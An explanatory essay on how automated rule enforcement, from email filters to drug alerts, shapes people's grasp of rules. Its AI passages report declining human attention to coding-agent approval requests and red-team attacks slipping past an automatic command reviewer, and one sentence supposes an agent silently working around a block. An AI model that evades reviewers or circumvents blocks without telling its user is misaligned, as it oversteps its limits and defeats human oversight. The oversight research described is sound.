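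The philosophical arguments concern what happens to people who never have to decide whether to follow a rule. *Digital Locks and the Automation of Virtue* (Kerr, 2010) discusses software that controls what people can do with music, films and books they have bought. Kerr starts from the idea that people become good partly by acquiring practical wisdom, the ability to judge what a situation calls for. With a digital lock, that judgement is made in advance, whether the lock allows an action or blocks it. Kerr argues that if such locks were everywhere, people would lose both the ability and the desire to develop practical wisdom.

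Practical wisdom also matters for revising rules, because people need it to see when a rule gives the wrong result. A salesperson who has never had to decide whether an accountant should receive a file may see nothing strange about a rule that forbids it.

But Kerr's conclusion is about locks used everywhere. A salesperson with one email filter still gets plenty of practice, because she makes dozens of other decisions a day about what to tell customers. People who work in buildings with locked doors don't seem to become less honest. The argument gets stronger as software takes over more decisions of the same kind, for example if an AI system checks every message, discount and contract a salesperson handles. Even then, nobody has tested this prediction by comparing the judgement of people who work with and without such systems.

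The legal theorist Roger Brownsword uses the term *technological management* for technology that limits what people can do instead of telling them what they ought to do. *Legal Protection and its Dependencies on Text-driven Normativity*, from the COHUBICOL research project on law and computing, endorses his view that a law nobody can disobey is a form of management rather than law. It adds that the same is true of norms that nobody can contest in court. If a firm allowed appeals, the explained block would pass a workplace version of this second test, but silent stripping would still fail it.

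Beyleveld and Brownsword, in *Punitive and preventive justice in an era of profiling, smart prediction*, describe what a community might lose under technological management. People who obey a rule because they think it right can no longer show this, and may stop thinking of it as a moral matter at all. People who would break the rule whenever it benefited them go unnoticed, so nobody tries to change their minds. People who object to the rule on principle cannot act on their objection, and this loss most directly affects revision of the rule.

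Their example of an objector is Rosa Parks, who refused to give up her seat to a white passenger. They quote the technology writer Evgeny Morozov, who points out that the driver asked her to move only because he could not predict how many white passengers would board. A bus with sensors and facial recognition would have seated everyone according to the rules, so Parks would never have been in a position to refuse. Morozov argues that laws are less likely to change without such confrontations.

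The example shows that protest can depend on inefficient enforcement, but not that protest needs a violation. Montgomery's Black residents boycotted the buses in response to Parks's arrest, but they could have boycotted an automated bus too. The seating rule was humiliating because everyone could see it. On Morozov's imagined bus, people can see the rule but can't break it, like the salesperson who is told why the system blocked them.

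A thought experiment by the philosopher Shannon Vallor, which Beyleveld and Brownsword also discuss, is closer to silent stripping. Vallor imagines an Athens where the laws work so smoothly that citizens are mostly unaware of what the laws say or do. The citizens almost never do wrong, but they cannot explain why their actions are good. Beyleveld and Brownsword conclude that such people's moral agency is compromised. If their circumstances changed, the citizens also could not tell that a law had stopped producing good results, because they never knew what it was supposed to produce.

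Despite these worries, Beyleveld and Brownsword don't reject technological management or insist that it be a last resort. In 2017, attackers drove vehicles into pedestrians on two London bridges. Concrete barriers can prevent such attacks whether or not anybody learns a moral lesson, whereas holding an attacker to account afterwards comes too late for the victims. Beyleveld and Brownsword are most troubled by technological management where people reasonably disagree about what is right, and they suggest that regulators use ordinary rules in those cases. By that standard, the firm could justify blocking patients' dental records completely, but sensible people might disagree about its treatment of clinics' accountants, so a person should be able to say no to that rule.

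### When automation starts the argument

Automation can also increase the pressure to change a rule, although the arguments so far assume that it reduces that pressure. In *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, Van Doren observes that anyone driving at the posted 55 miles per hour on a highway in suburban Maryland risks being hit from behind. He suggests that strict laws with little enforcement might be a kind of "optimal hypocrisy", because they satisfy the activists who demanded them. Automation would end this arrangement by fining drivers for what everybody does.

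*Uncivil Obedience*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, describes a group of motorists in California who used this gap in 1993 to protest against a 55-mile-per-hour limit by driving no faster than 55. They broke no law, yet infuriated the drivers behind them. Exact obedience, like disobedience, can therefore draw attention to a bad rule. The salespeople could do the same by sending the privacy manager every doubtful attachment for approval, but only if they knew about the rule.

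Officials seem to expect such reactions. According to the Cato Institute (2023), policymakers often decline to adopt technology that detects violations at almost no cost, and use it inconsistently when they do. Some observers say this is because enforcing a rule more strictly would hurt them politically. In 2018, Iowa's Senate voted to ban traffic enforcement cameras, and Custers reports that supporters of a ban wanted drivers to have "a sporting chance" of getting away with a violation. The anger in Iowa was at the cameras, though, not the speed limits. Automated enforcement may therefore lead people to demand less enforcement and leave a bad rule unchanged.

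On Wikipedia, a dispute about automation did change the rules. In 2010, volunteers debated whether to let a program called ClueBot remove vandalism, such as spam, profanity and deliberate falsehoods, without waiting for a person. University of Colorado Boulder's *The rise of the bot boss* describes a study of these debates that information systems researcher Jason Thatcher and four colleagues published in *MIS Quarterly* in January 2026. The researchers analysed several weeks of public discussion among editors, developers and Wikipedia's leaders during the approval process.

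Many contributors disliked the idea of a program overruling them. They could not change ClueBot, but they could take objections to the committee that decided what it was allowed to do, and the committee passed these on to the developers. The developers refined the bot's rules, limited its authority and created a formal way to challenge its decisions. Over time, the bot's error rate fell and people got better ways to review its work.

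ClueBot is a partial counterexample to the worry about invisible enforcement. When volunteers removed vandalism by hand, each could apply a slightly different idea of what vandalism was. The proposal to automate the work led them to discuss in public what the bot should remove and at what level of confidence. Much of the pressure to revise came from people reading the proposal, before the bot was in general use. Premise 4 of the argument, that revision needs either understanding or signals that only encounters produce, is therefore too strong, because a public proposal can produce signals too.

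Wikipedia had advantages that the firm lacks. Its editors help make the rules they are subject to, and anyone can see in a page's history what the bot removed. ClueBot caught only about 70% of vandalism, so volunteers still dealt with the rest and kept their own sense of what the norm meant. At the firm, the privacy manager approved a one-line summary of the filter, and the sales staff never heard about it.

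The study covers one bot and doesn't compare the site with a similar one that introduced a bot quietly. Some of the improvement may have come from better software rather than the debate. Archived discussions also include only people who spoke up, so they would miss a newcomer whose first honest edit was removed and who never came back.

Electronic tolls are the best comparison available, because toll increases were less common in election years until drivers no longer handed over the money. Both systems were automated, but drivers hardly noticed the tolls, while Wikipedia's editors noticed the bot at once. This fits the idea that pressure to revise a rule depends on whether people can see the enforcement, but roads and encyclopedias differ in too many other ways for two cases to prove it.

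### What enforcement logs leave out

A privacy manager with a good log may not need complaints. People who complain are rarely typical, because they tend to be confident, senior or especially annoyed. Suppose the 60 removed files were meant for accountants at 40 clinics, but all six complaints came from salespeople who deal with one large dental chain. Going by the complaints, the manager would make an exception for the chain. Going by the log, the manager would see that accountants all over the country had the same problem and that the rule needed a general change.

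Logs may matter even more as AI agents take over routine messages. If a salesperson's agent works around a block without telling her, she won't know to complain, and the log may be the only record of the conflict.

However, a log records only attempts, and people may stop trying once they know the rule. Suppose that salespeople need to send 100 files to accountants every year. In the first year of the explained block, they try to send all 100, and the log shows 100 firings. By the second year most of them know the rule, and they try only 20. The privacy manager may conclude that the problem has nearly gone away, although the salespeople still need to send all 100 files. Silent stripping can inflate the count instead. If each salesperson sends the file three times before giving up on the email system, the same 100 files produce 300 firings.

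A log also cannot show what would have happened if the filter had let a file through. The file never arrived, so nobody knows whether the accountant would have used it properly or leaked it. The pop-up provides some of this evidence because people can ignore it. If 40 salespeople send their files despite the warning and none of the files causes trouble, the manager can be 95% confident that fewer than about 7% of such files would cause trouble. But these 40 people chose to go ahead, perhaps because they knew their accountants well, so the manager learns little about the files that other salespeople held back.

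The categories in the log can also mislead. The legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger's 2010 article *Technologies of Compliance* is about the software that companies use to manage risk and comply with regulation. Such software can fix its managers' assumptions in place. The firm's filter treats anyone without a company address as an outsider, so its log lists the freelance analyst, a clinic's accountant and a thief under the same heading, "outside recipient". A monthly report of 60 blocked messages to outside recipients looks like evidence that the filter is needed, and each blocked reply to an accountant who asked for files makes it seem more necessary.

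Human reviewers have built-in assumptions too, but a sales manager who turned away an accountant would have known the person was an accountant. The privacy manager could recover that detail by calling a few of the people in the log and asking why they wanted the file. That would still miss anyone who isn't in the log, such as a clinic that bought its booking software elsewhere after hearing from another clinic how hard it was to get records out of the firm.

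## Ways to keep knowledge of automated rules alive

Premise 3 of the argument is that manuals, training and logs do not make up for lost encounters with a rule. If some other practice could easily make up for them, the dental-software firm could leave its filter silent and lose little. The obvious candidate is to notify people every time the software acts. Hospitals and AI companies have tried this on a large scale, and many people stopped paying attention to the notifications.

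### When people see every firing

Hospital software warns doctors when two drugs they have prescribed may interact dangerously. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that 92,272 orders at one hospital produced 7,098 such alerts, and doctors overrode 92% of them. The paper cites override rates of 58%, 88% and 95% in early studies and 91% to 96% in recent ones, so two decades of experience have not made doctors more willing to follow the alerts.

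As with the Spanish police officers, the override rate alone doesn't show how carefully people check. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre where each patient's stay produced an average of 48 alerts, 92% of which were clinically insignificant. A doctor who dismissed those 44 and acted on the other four would have an override rate of 92% without making a mistake.

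Large numbers of alerts seem to wear people down. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites research in which acceptance fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a patient's visit. At that rate, clinicians who accepted 50% of alerts when they got one per visit would accept about 12% when they got five. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* points out that false alarms can also make overriding a habit, so that clinicians dismiss correct alerts too. The medical centre withdrew its system and brought back a version with 75% fewer alerts, which clinicians accepted more readily.

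Claude Code, an AI coding agent, used to ask for approval before every command and file change, and Anthropic found that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so this figure, like the override rates, doesn't show whether people were reading the requests. To test this, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do a coding task and replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

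The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, although they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that the requests didn't work, since it made automatic approval the default that August. OpenAI had already introduced a similar system, and *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's coding agent then stopped for human approval about 200 times less often.

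Neither the hospitals nor Anthropic measured what people learned. But someone who approves a clearly dangerous command probably hasn't taken in the request, and so can't have learned much from it. Making enforcement visible puts the rules in front of people again, but it doesn't make them attentive, and inattentive people learn little, as with electronic tolls.

People pay attention to some requests. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may have rejected many plans because they preferred another approach rather than saw a danger, but they must have read the plans. Plans come up less often than commands and concern something the user cares about. The explained block on customer records has the same advantages, since it would stop the average salesperson only twice a year. The firm would lose these advantages if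 it displayed a notice for every rule in the filter.

### Nudges and ethical competence

A firm could also steer people towards the right choice by making it easier, without blocking the others, which behavioural scientists call a nudge. For example, the email program might suggest sending totals instead of names, and the salesperson would only have to click "accept".

Friedland, Balkin and Myrseth (2024) warn in *The Hazards of Putting Ethics on Autopilot* that employees who rely on such suggestions may lose some of their ability to think through ethical decisions. The article appeared in *MIT Sloan Management Review* under a subheading that begins "Research shows", but the research is their own academic paper, *Beyond the Brave New Nudge*, which presents a theoretical argument and no tests of employees. They argue that people become ethically competent by reflecting on their choices, and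 that nudges mostly work by making reflection unnecessary.

Their best-known example is a study of Israeli daycare centres that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. Late pickups nearly doubled, apparently because parents now saw lateness as a service they could pay for. The number stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. This shows that an intervention's effect on how people understand a rule can outlast the intervention. But a fine is highly visible, so the example provides little evidence about the effects of software that quietly suggests the right answer.

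*'Good Nudge Lullaby'*, by de Haan and Linde, reports an experiment in which people repeatedly chose among options, one of which was preselected. The preselected option was always good for one group and random for another. After 25 rounds, the good defaults became random too, according to *Default options can lead to poorer choices*, a report from the Norwegian School of Economics. People who had grown used to good defaults kept following them more than the other group did, and made worse choices as a result. They may have stopped checking the defaults without losing any ability to choose well. The effect resembles automation complacency, and it appeared within a single experiment.

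Friedland and colleagues propose "boosts", which teach people to make better decisions themselves. A program that detects a rude sentence in an email could ask the writer to rephrase it instead of offering a replacement. At the firm, a pop-up could ask the salesperson whether the clinic has agreed to share the file. Unlike a suggested replacement, this question would draw attention to the rule's purpose. Some evidence suggests that the effects of such practice can last. The researchers cite training games that reduced biased judgements both immediately and two months later. But if the question appeared with every email, people would soon answer it without thinking, as they did with the permission requests.

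### Explanations that appear by themselves

The accountants at AccComp could press a key to see how their software had reached a figure, but they rarely did. In *Can Knowledge Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?*, Arnold, Collier and colleagues (2018) tested whether people learn more when such explanations appear automatically. The team, which included both founders of the theory of technology dominance, trained 67 accountants in Australia for three days. The trainees had worked for an average of 21 months in insolvency, where an accountant takes over a company in financial trouble and decides whether to close, sell or rescue it.

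The trainees worked through realistic cases with a program that gave expert advice. They always made their own recommendation before seeing the program's, then wrote down the reasons for their final decision. The researchers varied two features of the program. Explanations appeared either automatically or only on request, and the automatic ones started with definitions and became more advanced over the three days. The program displayed 25 pieces of information either alphabetically or in a layout based on how 14 experts related them to one another.

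Before and after the training, each trainee arranged the 25 items on a screen according to how closely they were related. The researchers scored each arrangement from 0 to 1 for its similarity to the experts' and considered scores above 0.3 strong agreement.

| Version of the program | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical, explanations on request | 0.212 | 0.197 | −0.015 |
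| Alphabetical, automatic explanations | 0.230 | 0.248 | +0.018 |
| Expert layout, explanations on request | 0.248 | 0.272 | +0.024 |
| Expert layout, automatic explanations | 0.238 | 0.274 | +0.036 |

The layout had a statistically significant effect. The explanations had a weaker effect, and even in a one-sided test, a result that large had a 10% probability of arising by chance. Trainees who had both scored almost the same as those who had only the layout.

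The researchers could not assign people to versions at random. Each training session used one version, and firms sent staff to whichever session suited them, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The layout result is also hard to interpret because those trainees spent about two days looking at a picture of the experts' arrangement, then earned a higher score for producing something similar. They may have absorbed how experts think about insolvency, or they may have remembered the picture. The trainees who saw only the explanations had no picture to copy, so their smaller gain may be more informative. The paper doesn't report whether anybody made better decisions.

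An explanation can also direct attention away from a mistake. The British financial regulator, the FCA, tested several ways of explaining algorithm-assisted credit decisions. The type that worked best on average, which focused on the data, helped people notice when the algorithm had ignored relevant information but made them worse at noticing errors in the data. If the firm's filter reports "12 customers' email addresses found", the salesperson may realize that the filter didn't take the clinic's consent into account, but she may also be less likely to check whether those 12 people are customers.

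### Having to explain a decision to someone else

*‘Let Me Explain’* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) describes a large German bank where staff explained the software's decisions to customers but did not learn the rules by doing so. A firm might expect them to learn this way, because people often discover what they don't understand when they try to explain it.

In 2017, the bank had an AI system start making the final decision on loans. Its loan consultants submitted the customer's details to the system. They could no longer change the outcome, but they still had to explain it. When the system refused a loan, it printed a page of reasons, which the consultants often could not understand. One wondered how a customer with an above-average income and no debts could be in an "unstable financial situation".

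Mayer followed the case from January 2019 to January 2025, observing the bank for about 31 days and conducting 70 interviews and conversations with consultants and customers. Instead of showing customers the page, the consultants tended to give reasons of their own. One said it was convenient to blame inflation for a new income threshold, since customers had no way of knowing otherwise. Another told a customer that he must have a bad credit history. The customer knew of no debts and was puzzled, but he didn't argue. These explanations gave customers a false idea of the rule and taught the consultants nothing about it.

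The outcome was different at a plant-breeding company in the same study, where machines had replaced workers who sorted seeds by sight and touch. At first the sorters behaved like the loan consultants and attributed rejections to the seeds' colour, regardless of why the machine had rejected them. But the supply chain managers needed the explanations to decide which country to send each batch to, and they complained that "colour" didn't help. The sorters began to study the machines' images and compare them with how the seeds grew. They met the managers every week, ran small research projects and eventually taught the managers to read the images themselves.

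Mayer and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to feedback. A bank customer applies for a loan once every few years and assumes that the consultant knows best, while the supply chain managers came back every week with specific questions. The sorters also had the seeds in front of them and could find out how they grew, whereas a loan consultant never learns whether a rejected customer would have repaid. The study can't separate these causes because it covered only one workplace of each kind. Nobody tested how well the sorters understood the machines.

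The consultants could not overrule the system, which may also have discouraged them from trying to understand it. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports on a field experiment in which loan officers had more freedom. Those encouraged to question the AI's recommendations made fairer and more accurate decisions than those encouraged to accept them. This result doesn't show that they understood the rules better, but people have more reason to learn a rule if they can act on what they know.

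For the dental-software firm, the clinics are the nearest equivalent of the supply chain managers. They know why they want a file and will notice a poor excuse for blocking it. The privacy manager would probably learn more from a monthly call explaining a few blocked files to the clinics concerned than from the log.

### Practice with and without the machine

Guided help is another way to keep people thinking. In the school mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues described earlier, the unrestricted chatbot harmed pupils' exam scores, but the tutor that made them engage with the problems did not. Tsipursky reports that this tutor raised practice scores by 127%, but it did not significantly raise exam scores. At the firm, a guided assistant might respond to "May I send this?" by asking who the recipient is and what the clinic agreed to. The firm could not judge this assistant by how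 few violations occur while people use it, because the pupils' higher practice scores did not lead to significantly higher exam scores.

Practice cases give people violations to find. In airport security, for example, software inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag and afterwards tells the screener that it was a test. A practice case checks and trains the person, whereas a seeded test checks the software. Practice cases may also counteract the prevalence effect. Under the bell-curve model used earlier for suspicious emails, a sales manager who reviews 1,000 messages a month, of which 10 break the rule, would miss about five violations. Adding 42 practice cases would raise the share of violations to 5%. The manager would then miss about three of the real ones, but would also wrongly stop about seven harmless messages instead of one.

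This assumes that practice cases affect the manager in the same way as real violations. If they are easy to recognize, the manager may learn to spot only those. The practice cases should also include messages that the filter judged wrongly, because a set that it always gets right would teach managers to trust it. Tsipursky describes a study of 758 knowledge workers in which those with AI help did better on tasks within the AI's abilities, but were 19% less likely to solve a problem chosen to lie outside them.

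Periodic manual work goes further, because people make every decision themselves for a while. One morning a month, the sales managers could judge 30 messages without seeing the filter's verdicts, then compare their decisions with the filter's, which would also serve as an audit. The evidence for periodic manual work is indirect. In one study, airline pilots who never practised navigating without the computer had trouble doing so, but the study didn't test whether a little regular practice would have been enough.

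The firm can't keep up manual practice for every rule. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, offer a method for choosing which jobs to keep in human hands, developed at a research lab of the bank Santander. Part of it is a score for the risk of losing unwritten knowledge:

risk = 0.4 × (1 − c) + 0.3 × i + 0.3 × e

Here c is how fully people can write the knowledge down, i is how hard the loss would be to reverse, and e is how much harm errors would do, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A job that scores 0.7 or more stays with people. One senior role in the paper scores 0.56, which is low enough to automate. But the method also adds 0.03 to the score each year, on the assumption that the risk grows as AI takes over routine cases, so after five years the same role would score 0.71 and stay with people. The weights are the lab's own judgement, and the paper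 applies them only to simplified examples. Still, the idea that a job can be safe to automate today and risky in five years gives the firm a reason to repeat the assessment.

Rotating the ownership of a rule also protects against losing knowledge when an employee leaves. AccComp relied on one "key user", who left. Suppose each employee has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year, independently of the others. If only one person understands the rule, the firm has a 20% chance of losing that knowledge that year. If three people have each spent a year as its owner, the chance that all of them leave is 0.8%. A handover also makes the old owner explain the exceptions to somebody who will ask about them. But a new owner knows less than an experienced one, and a former owner's knowledge goes out of date. None of the research on skill erosion described so far tested rotation.

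Short tests need fewer resources than the other practices. Psychologists have long known that recalling something strengthens the memory more than rereading it. Tests should therefore help people remember that a rule exists and what it says. A multiple-choice quiz about the policy's wording would do little for their judgement, but questions about new cases would do more.

| Practice | Part of understanding it mainly protects | Strength of the evidence | Cost |
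|---|---|---|---|
| Showing every firing | That the rule exists | Good evidence that people stop reading frequent notices | Low per notice, but rises with every rule |
| Questions that prompt reflection | What the rule is for | Mostly theoretical | Interruptions |
| Automatic explanations | What it requires and what it is for | Suggestive, from one small study without random assignment | Writing the explanations and keeping them correct |
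| Explaining decisions to people who ask questions | Its application, purpose and exceptions | Suggestive, from a comparison of workplaces | Regular meetings |
| Guided help | How it applies to a new case | One large randomized experiment with pupils, which found no loss but no clear gain | Slower answers |
| Practice cases | Its application and exceptions | Plausible, but untested for company rules | Preparing realistic cases |
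| Periodic manual work | Its application and exceptions | Indirect, from pilots and accountants | Experienced people's time |
| Rotating ownership | What it is for and who can change it | None | Handovers and less experienced owners |
| Short tests | That it exists and what it requires | Strong for memory in general, but untested for company rules | A few minutes per person |

### A plan for 200 salespeople

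Suppose the dental-software firm wants its 200 salespeople to know the important rules without sending them too many notices. It could sort the rules in its filter by how often they fire and whether applying them takes judgement.

| Rule | Firings a year | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Customer records may not leave the firm | 400 | Show and explain every time |
| The filter hides patients' names in screenshots sent to outside technical support | 12,000 | Explain each person's first firing and a random one in 20 after that |
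| The filter adds the firm's postal address to outgoing emails | About 1 million | Leave silent, but include it in a public list of rules |
| Clinics' bank details may not leave the firm | About 1 | Cover in tests and practice cases |

The rule on customer records has exceptions and affects clinics directly, so each block should give the reason and name the privacy manager as the person to ask. The screenshot rule fires about 60 times a year for each salesperson. If each notice takes a minute, showing one every time would take 200 hours a year across all salespeople, while the sample of about 790 notices takes 13 hours. Each notice has to say that the filter hides names every time, usually without a message. Otherwise, a salesperson who sees no notice may think the filter has left the names in.

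Adding a postal address takes no judgement, so doing it automatically without notice does no harm. The rule on bank details is important, but it applies so rarely that even the most instructive notice would reach about one person a year, and the firm has to teach it in some other way.

To find out whether any of this works, the firm should test people before it changes anything. A test with two questions on each of the six parts of understanding would take about 15 minutes. Salespeople would answer without access to the policy or the filter. Some questions would cover what the policy requires and others what the filter does, such as whether a salesperson may send a list of nine customers to a freelancer and whether the filter would stop it. The firm would then introduce the notices for a randomly chosen half of the staff and test everyone again after six months, with new questions of similar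 difficulty.

If scores typically vary by 20 percentage points from person to person, the difference between two groups of 100 has a margin of error of 1.96 × 20 × √(2/100), or about 5.5 points. The firm could detect an improvement of 10 points but not one of 3. Colleagues in the two groups will talk to each other, which would make the notices look less effective than they are. Assigning whole teams to one group or the other would reduce this problem but increase the margin of error.

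Neither group has received notices about bank details, so both should improve about equally on that question. If the group with notices improves more on it, something other than the notices is probably responsible. The firm could also switch the notices off for three months and test again, to see whether people have learned the rule or just got used to reminders.

The sales managers and the privacy manager need a different test, because they have to recognize the filter's mistakes. Each could review the filter's decisions on 40 old messages, where 10 of the decisions are wrong. The test would count how many of the 10 mistakes they find and how many of the 30 correct decisions they overturn. Overall accuracy would be misleading, because someone who approves all 40 decisions would be right 75% of the time without finding any mistakes.

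### Time spent on people or on the system

Those notices and tests would take the salespeople about 133 hours in the first year, including 100 for the two rounds of testing. If ten sales managers also spend an hour on practice cases every quarter, the total is about 173 hours. At $60 an hour, that comes to about $10,400, plus the privacy manager's preparation time. If a leak costs $50,000, the plan would have to prevent one about every five years to pay for itself through prevented leaks alone, or one about every eleven years without the testing. A critic could reasonably say that an engineer would achieve more by spending the same time on the filter.

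Anthropic's experiment supports the critic. Its automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of the 116 that it let through. If the software and the testers had both checked every command, they would have stopped 89.6% of them, compared with 89.0% for the software alone. People who click through hundreds of requests therefore add almost nothing as a second check. If the firm already knows that its filter can't open locked spreadsheets, fixing that is a better use of time than asking 200 people to watch for them.

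People have to know what an automated reviewer is supposed to stop in order to improve it. Apollo Research, an outside company, needed that knowledge to design artificial attacks for testing Anthropic's reviewer. It inserted the attacks into records of real coding sessions and reported which ones got through. After Anthropic made changes based on the results, the reviewer's miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

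The engineer at the dental-software firm likewise can't decide whether a clinic's accountant may have the clinic's records. That decision requires a few people who know the rule's purpose and exceptions and regularly see cases that the filter got wrong. If the firm can carry out only part of the plan, it should therefore drop the salespeople's notices about screenshots before the managers' practice cases, which take 40 hours a year.
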